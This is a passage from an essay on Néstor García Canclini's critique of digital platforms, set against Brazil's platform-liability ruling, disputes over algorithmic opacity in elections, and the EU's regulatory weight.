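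Brazil's Congress tried to pass a broad platform law in 2023. The day before the scheduled vote, Google put a link on its Brazilian home page warning that the bill could increase confusion about what was true and false. The lower house postponed the vote, and the bill stalled. When García Canclini charged in 2020 that platforms "interfere" in politics, he lacked evidence of intent. Google's intent was plain in this case, although it was lobbying about its own business and not trying to elect anybody.

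In June 2025 the Supreme Court acted instead. One of its two cases concerned a woman who had found a fake Facebook profile in her name. Under a 2014 law, a platform was generally liable for a user's post only if it had disobeyed a court order to remove it. By eight votes to three, the justices found that this rule did not give enough protection. For most unlawful content, a platform can now be liable if it ignores a complaint from the person affected, though defamation still requires a court order. The court presumes platforms liable for paid advertisements and for posts spread by bot networks. It left private messages on services such as WhatsApp under the old rule.

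The part of the ruling about bots addresses one of García Canclini's worries, but the ruling does much less about opacity. Platforms must publish annual reports on complaints, advertisements and paid promotion, but the reports need not explain how platforms rank ordinary posts. The ruling could even make matters worse, because a company that fears being sued may delete lawful posts, and the people who wrote them may struggle to find out why, although the court told platforms to guarantee due process.

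The dispute over Meta in Brazil's 2026 election showed that the liability ruling does little about how platforms rank posts. If a platform showed one candidate's posts to fewer people, there would be no unlawful post to report. In El Mostrador's *La caja negra de los algoritmos* (2026), published after complaints against the company, Guilherme Canela of UNESCO warned that algorithms influence elections and that their opacity makes them hard even for authorities to oversee. García Canclini had described opacity mainly as a problem for users, while Canela describes it as a problem for regulators too. The complaints do not prove bias, but without access to the ranking data outsiders can neither confirm the accusation nor clear the company.

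### "From citizens to users"

García Canclini returned to the subject in Buenos Aires in November 2026, as a guest at a conference on how Latin Americans had thought about globalisation in the 1990s. Sánchez Sorondo (2026) interviewed him for the daily La Nación and took the title from his words, *Hay una desposesión que nos reduce de ciudadanos a usuarios* (There is a dispossession that reduces us from citizens to users). According to the newspaper's summary, he warned about the controlling power of algorithms but acknowledged that the technology also brings enormous benefits in certain areas. He had made a similar concession in 2019, when he asked whether MeToo, the Argentine movement Ni Una Menos or long-distance scientific collaboration would have been possible without digital networks.

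The new phrase makes a stronger claim than he made to the Brazilians in 2021, when he said that a produser was not yet a citizen. People can be "reduced" to users only if they were citizens before, and it is hard to say when most Latin Americans had full citizenship. García Canclini left Argentina because of the 1976 coup and settled in Mexico, where one party held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. Many people in the region gained a meaningful vote only a few years before they got the internet. Opinion surveys do not show a steady decline in support for democracy either. The book cites a Latinobarómetro finding that average support in the region was 48% in 2018, but it was 52% in 2024, when platforms were at least as much a part of daily life. It would be safer to say that people have kept their political rights while companies make more of the decisions that affect them, and that those rights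 give people little say in what companies decide.

García Canclini also told Sánchez Sorondo that the European Union was perhaps the most powerful attempt to assert a regional identity and protect a market against globalisation. He grouped it loosely with the World Social Forum and Mexico's Zapatista rebels, but stressed that they do not form an organised opposition. In 2021 he had cited the Union's loss of importance as a sign that the world was deglobalising. His later view fits its digital laws better, because a market of 450 million people is too big for a technology company to abandon. Latin America has more people, but its governments regulate platforms country by country. The failure to make lasting regional agreements, which he criticises at the start of the 2019 book, may therefore have deprived Latin Americans of more power over platforms than he suggests there.
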